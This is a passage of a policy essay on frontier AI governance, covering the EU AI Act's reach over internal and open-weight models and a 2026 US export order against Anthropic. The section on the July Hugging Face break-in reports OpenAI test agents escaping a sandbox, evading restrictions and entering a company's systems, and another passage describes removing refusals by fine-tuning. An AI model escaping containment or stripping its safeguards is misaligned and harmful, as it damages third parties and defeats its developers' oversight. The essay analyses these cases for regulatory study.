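A company that invents a safety method pays for the research, while its competitors can use the published result at little cost. Arbel called this the appropriability problem. If safety helps to sell a product, the inventor has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. He suggested patents with compulsory licences at modest fees, which would give the inventor some income without letting it block others. The fees would still make adoption more expensive. In the earlier example, a fee of 4 would raise the cost from 15 to 19, so an access reward of 8 would no longer be enough.

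Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. A novice tester may record a failed task as evidence that a model is safe, when an experienced tester following the same published instructions might notice that a badly configured tool caused the failure and try again. Developers and institutes can acquire this skill by hiring experienced staff or working alongside them, which favours those with money and good connections.

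Other findings are dangerous to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026 and wrote working attacks for some of them, with some runs costing under $50. A full account of how testers brought out these skills would help other developers test their own models, but it could also help attackers. It could help competitors build more capable models too, since a method that reveals hidden abilities may also show how to use them.

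The Frontier Model Forum tries to avoid this problem by sharing information only among its members. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts by outsiders to gain access to them and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum said members had successfully shared such information, but did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Developers outside the group do not benefit directly, and outsiders cannot tell whether any member changed its safeguards as a result.

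### Which methods are ready to become technical standards

A technical standard could turn scattered methods into something companies can follow and auditors can check. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that international standards bodies should not try to standardise the newest methods. They distinguished "leading-edge" problems, where methods are still changing, from "trailing-edge" ones, where practice is better established.

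Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take 18 to 36 months to develop. If a standard begun in January 2026 took three years, a test designed for the models of 2026 could be useless by the time it appeared in January 2029. Committees typically revise standards every five years, though they can do so sooner, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). ISO also sells most of its standards rather than publishing them for free.

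Roberts and Ziosi suggested that standards bodies write general rules for managing risk, while government institutes and industry groups write detailed technical specifications that they could update more often. A standard might require a developer to test each new model for hacking skills before release and record how hard the testers tried to draw them out. A separate specification would name the current test. This division would also resolve an apparent conflict with a 2024 plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which listed shared testing practices and incident response as ready for standardisation. A committee can agree on how to carry out and document a test before anyone settles on the best questions.

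Their case study was fairness in language models, which countries define differently. One interviewee said that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Governments are less likely to disagree about severe risks, such as whether a model should help someone build a biological weapon. But the slow pace of standards bodies is at least as serious a problem for frontier safety as for fairness, because tests can quickly become too easy for new models.

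Companies need a reason to adopt even a mature standard. Railway companies adopt a common track width because trains cannot otherwise cross between networks, but an AI model works without a shared safety standard. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few companies had adopted international AI standards and that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from the committees writing them. They thought legal backing or certification could encourage adoption. Models that change constantly are difficult to certify, because a certificate may soon lose its value. Some interviewees therefore preferred to certify the company, which would show a regulator how it manages risk, though each new model would still need separate safety tests.

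## Limits of market access as leverage: unsold models, open weights and supplier governments

A large market can influence a developer's safety practices only if the risk comes from something the developer sells there, the market's government can shut the developer out, and the developer's own government permits the sale and tolerates the conditions attached to it.

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how these conditions can fail. In June, the US government stopped Anthropic from supplying two models to Europeans. In July, a model that OpenAI had never released helped break into another company. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cause a different problem, because a government that excludes the developer from its market cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

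### When a model counts as placed on the market

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only if a provider places the model on the market. A free release can count, because the Act's definitions, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, cover any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. Copying a model onto a customer's servers also counts, according to European Commission examples listed by Freshfields.

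The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that people or other programs use to access it. A provider of a system has duties if it sells the system or "puts it into service", which includes using it for its own purposes in the EU. The matching clause on general-purpose models covers only placing them on the market. On a first reading, a developer that keeps a model to itself has no duties for it.

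The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by counting internal use that affects people's rights in the EU or is essential to a product the developer sells there. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would probably be covered. One that used the model in San Francisco to find bugs in its training code might not be, unless the work was essential to such a product. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

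Lawyers could cite Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, for either side. In the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, it exempts "purely internal processes" that meet neither of the Commission's conditions. It also provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but excludes models that developers use before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

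### Two readings of internal use

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argued that the EU AI Act may cover models that developers never release. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued for this reading in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

Pistillo argues that a model needs tools and permissions before it can write code or run experiments, so the developer has to build it into a system. On this argument, the developer puts the system into service when staff begin using it for their work. Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market, so the developer's duties for that model would then apply.

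He also argued that if internal models were excluded, the Act would, strangely, cover some of a developer's weaker, specialised systems but not its most capable general-purpose models. The most capable models can remain internal for some time. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

This argument has a geographic weakness. Under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, and much frontier research takes place in California. Pistillo considered another way the Act might apply, since it also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. But a research model's output may never leave the laboratory.

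The Act also has two research exclusions. One covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo read this narrowly, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the Act in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

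Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, read the AI Act more narrowly. He thought it generally did not cover internal research models or tests before release, so incidents during controlled tests could escape regulation. He found a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because an internal model is not part of the service that law regulates. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page supports his view on testing, describing research, development and prototyping before release as outside the AI Act.

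Pistillo and Huijts would both exclude testing done before a company starts using a model internally. They differ more on everyday internal use, where Pistillo would apply the Act once staff rely on the model for their work and Huijts would generally wait until the model is released. A regulator would struggle to tell when testing ended and use began, because an engineer may test a model in the morning and have it write code in the afternoon.

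### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which began on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

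The agents exploited an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them in the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

The table applies the two readings to the main facts.

| Fact | If the Act covers internal use | If it generally covers only released models |
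|---|---|---|
| An internal research model had the largest confirmed role | Covered if OpenAI was already using it for other work with a link to the EU | Not covered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol also took part | Covered if it was in service or on the market in the EU | Covered only if it was on the EU market |
| OpenAI was running a test | Excluded if the model was not yet in use | Excluded if the model was not yet on the market |
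| The agents reached real systems | The exclusion for tests may no longer apply | The exclusion probably still applies, because nobody planned a real-world test |

Part of the case could therefore depend on whether OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market. If so, the company had duties for that model under Article 55, whatever the legal status of the research model. Arnold and Llerena contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with the unreleased research model, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described the models involved as unreleased.

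Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the July incident reportable under the Act but warned that future incidents may not be. The hardest case would be an incident caused entirely by a model that the developer used only for research and never intended to sell.

A Commission official suggested a broader basis for enforcement. According to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx, the official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) thought the research exemption excluded testing from the Act. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only once a model had escaped, so the Commission could respond to damage but would have no clear power to require a stronger sandbox beforehand.

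US state laws have a stronger connection to the laboratory but may not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena found that the incident could fit only one of the four reportable categories, a model deceiving its developer. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably did not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident show materially greater catastrophic risk, since it caused no injuries and limited financial harm.

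### Making a company answer for models it does not sell

The EU's best remedy is probably to require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to manage the risks from its internal models too. The company could then lose European revenue because of a model it had never offered there. MLex reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing.

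Suppose internal precautions cost a developer $50 million a year, and a breach could bring a fine of $600 million, the EU maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Complying is cheaper if the developer thinks its chance of receiving the full fine in a given year is above about 8.3%.

Breaches by internal models are hard to find. Customers and researchers can examine a released model, but they may not know that an internal one exists, and the developer may not know what its own model has done. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs after the Hugging Face attack. A faulty configuration had left those tests connected to the internet. A rule that requires developers to report incidents would therefore also need to require them to look for incidents.

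A European amendment would still not cover a laboratory that sells nothing in the EU. The government where the laboratory is located has more power over it, as California and New York show. Arnold and Llerena wanted state laws to require regular reports on non-public models. Tying reports to a release can encourage a company to rush its assessment, and less information can be reported if the company skips the assessment.

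Foreign regulators would benefit from these reports only if they had access to them. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement. But some US state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of internal use, so a warning sent to one state might not reach other regulators.

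### What changes when anyone can download a model

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can add a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. It loses this control over copies that people download. An open-weight model spreads much as a published test method does, because people can pass the files across borders without the developer's help.

A downloaded open-weight model does not include the filters on the developer's servers. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can weaken those refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to reverse, because the user has to find that material and train the model on it. A well-funded group with the right expertise may still be able to do this.

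The AI Act gives some open-weight models lighter duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model qualifies only if it is released under a genuinely free and open-source licence, is not monetised, and has public parameters, architecture and usage information. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
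| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative for a foreign provider | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

The threshold of 10^25 operations matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. A provider of an open model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has no systemic-risk duties unless the European Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

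Once a user has removed a model's safeguards, there may be nobody responsible for the risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person who does it would not become a provider, though they may still be punished under other laws for what they do with the model.

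### Developers with no business in Europe

A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by releasing weights under a licence that excludes Europe. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that a developer is unlikely to count as a provider if it has clearly excluded distribution and use of its model there. A company that builds the model into a European product anyway can take on the provider's duties. A start-up in Berlin would have trouble documenting how someone else trained the model, so it would probably choose a different model.

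This makes the EU's rules fairly effective against excluded open models in ordinary commerce, but much less effective against a criminal group that downloads the files privately. Such a group may be the main concern when a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

If a developer without European customers ignores the Act, the EU can still open a case. The Commission can ask the developer to withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, or fine it up to €15 million even if it has little revenue. But the Commission would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European assets or staff, and a company that earns nothing in Europe would lose little if it were shut out of the market.

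If a developer gives away weights but also sells hosted access or other services in Europe, the EU could still threaten those sales. Virkkunen has confirmed that the AI Office sent its questions to Chinese companies as well as American ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Requests to companies outside Europe are easy to send, though, so the replies will show more about the EU's influence.

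### Acting before the weights are public

The most useful time to regulate an open-weight model is before its release. A regulator could require the developer to fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, then measure what the copy can do. The developer could also offer hosted access for several months before publishing the weights, to find problems its testers missed. If it found a serious danger, it could still withhold the weights.

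Delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models works only if every developer capable of building them takes part. If ten developers hold back such a model and an eleventh publishes one, users everywhere can download it. Governments can press hosting sites to remove the files, but other sites and private users may keep copies.

Safeguards on closed models can delay misuse only for as long as those models stay ahead of open ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January and an open one matches it in September, software companies have eight months to find and fix the flaws that attackers could exploit. With a two-month gap, restrictions on closed models achieve little unless open developers adopt them too.

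The average gap between open and closed models can mislead because models do not improve equally at everything. An open model could write software almost as well as the best closed model but trail it in biology. For safety policy, the relevant measure is how far closed models lead in each dangerous skill after testers have removed the open model's refusals. A rule that delayed only closed developers would shorten that lead.

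### The American export order of June 2026

Even a developer that complies with every European rule needs its own government's permission to export. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

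Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It saw no way to comply while keeping the service open to Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told Anthropic they acted after learning of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which was built on Mythos but meant to block access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could elicit similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. It argued that recalling models on this basis would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

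The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had not used the power as broadly as this before, to cover every foreign national in the world.

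The administration's motives are hard to judge because the order is secret. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and some critics saw the order as punishment. Others thought the company had invited the order by presenting Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Either way, the order had nothing to do with whether Anthropic met the EU's requirements.

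The restrictions soon affected OpenAI too. By 26 June, only partners approved by the US government could use Fable 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. A Lawfare article reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The order against Anthropic ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

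### Europe's dependence on its suppliers

The June order showed that a supplier's government can act faster and more widely than a government that controls a market. The Commission can restrict a model in the EU, but the United States stopped Anthropic from supplying two models anywhere. It did so within hours and without first having to prove a breach of a published safety standard.

A ban on access by foreign nationals could also stop Europe from checking the models. Read literally, the order would have barred Anthropic from giving the AI Office's evaluators access to a model, even if they had a legal right to it. The Commission's enforcement powers began a month after the order ended, so the two governments' demands did not conflict. By late July, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse Mythos, while the Commission was still negotiating its own tests, according to EFE's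 *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Dependence also makes the EU's own threats less credible. Let H be the harm that Europe would avoid by excluding a dangerous model, D the value of that model to European users, and a the share of this value that they could get from alternatives. Exclusion makes sense for Europe if:

H > (1 − a) × D

If H is 30 and D is 100, alternatives must replace more than 70% of the model's value before Europe gains from excluding it. A developer that knows this may doubt that the EU will carry out a threat to remove its best model. The developer may still take the threat of a fine seriously, since a fine doesn't directly harm European users.

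The EU's technology chief responded to the order by insisting that Europe was not a security risk, as The Star reported. In October, Virkkunen said the most important task was to develop European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on American or Chinese ones, according to TVN24. This fits a wider "tech sovereignty" strategy, which AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described as combining digital regulation with investment in AI infrastructure. The concern about American and Chinese suppliers behind these plans was already growing before June, so the order may only have made it more urgent.

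Building European alternatives is the best long-term remedy, because it raises a and puts the supplier under European law. It will be slow and expensive, and users may still prefer a more capable American model. Having a European supplier could also weaken political support for the rules. In July 2025, Mistral AI joined Airbus, ASML and more than 40 other companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). A government that has invested heavily in its own frontier developer may be more willing to grant such requests.

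Buying from several American companies is quicker but offers less protection, as the spread of the June restrictions to OpenAI showed. Open-weight models protect better against a US supply ban, because a company can keep running a copy it already has. But that also makes it difficult for EU regulators to withdraw a model if they later decide it is dangerous.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

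A supplier's government can also use its trade with a market to object to that market's rules. President Trump described the EU's technology regulations as a form of tax, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025), which summarised a Politico report. His administration had urged the EU to abandon the planned Code of Practice, a request that became public in April 2025. House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan complained that EU rules restricted Americans' freedom of speech.

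In June 2025, Virkkunen told ministers in Luxembourg that the EU should not rule out delaying parts of the AI Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. A month later, after Mistral AI and other European companies asked for a pause, a Commission spokesman refused.

The EU eventually changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* called it the first major amendment to the Act. The Omnibus delayed duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not delay the duties for frontier models.

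| EU measure | What happened after the US objections | Is this a sign that pressure worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Published in July 2025 | No, unless pressure softened the text |
| Frontier duties | Began in August 2025, as planned | No |
| Fines for breaching frontier duties | Became possible in August 2026, as planned | No, though the Commission has not yet imposed one |
| High-risk duties | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Possibly, but there are other explanations |
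| Competition rules for large platforms | Google fined €890 million in July 2026 | No |

Unfinished standards and lobbying within the EU explain the delay better than American pressure does. Virkkunen had named late standards as a reason a year earlier. The frontier duties fall mainly on American companies, so they would have been the obvious ones to delay under American pressure, but the EU instead delayed duties that also bind thousands of European businesses. American pressure may still have strengthened the case for a delay that European companies already wanted.

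The fine on Google, reported by etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), also suggests that the Commission was willing to accept some conflict with Washington. According to AP, recent fines on American technology companies had irritated Trump. But one competition case does not show how the Commission will treat OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models matter more to American national security.

Fixed dates in legislation offer some protection against pressure. The Commission could not postpone the frontier duties by itself, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. But it decides which companies to investigate, how quickly to proceed and how large a fine to impose. The United States could threaten tariffs on European cars or medicines, and those exports may be worth far more to Europe than a stricter test of an AI model. The Commission could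 then leave the law unchanged but enforce it leniently, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had given in or found the evidence weak.
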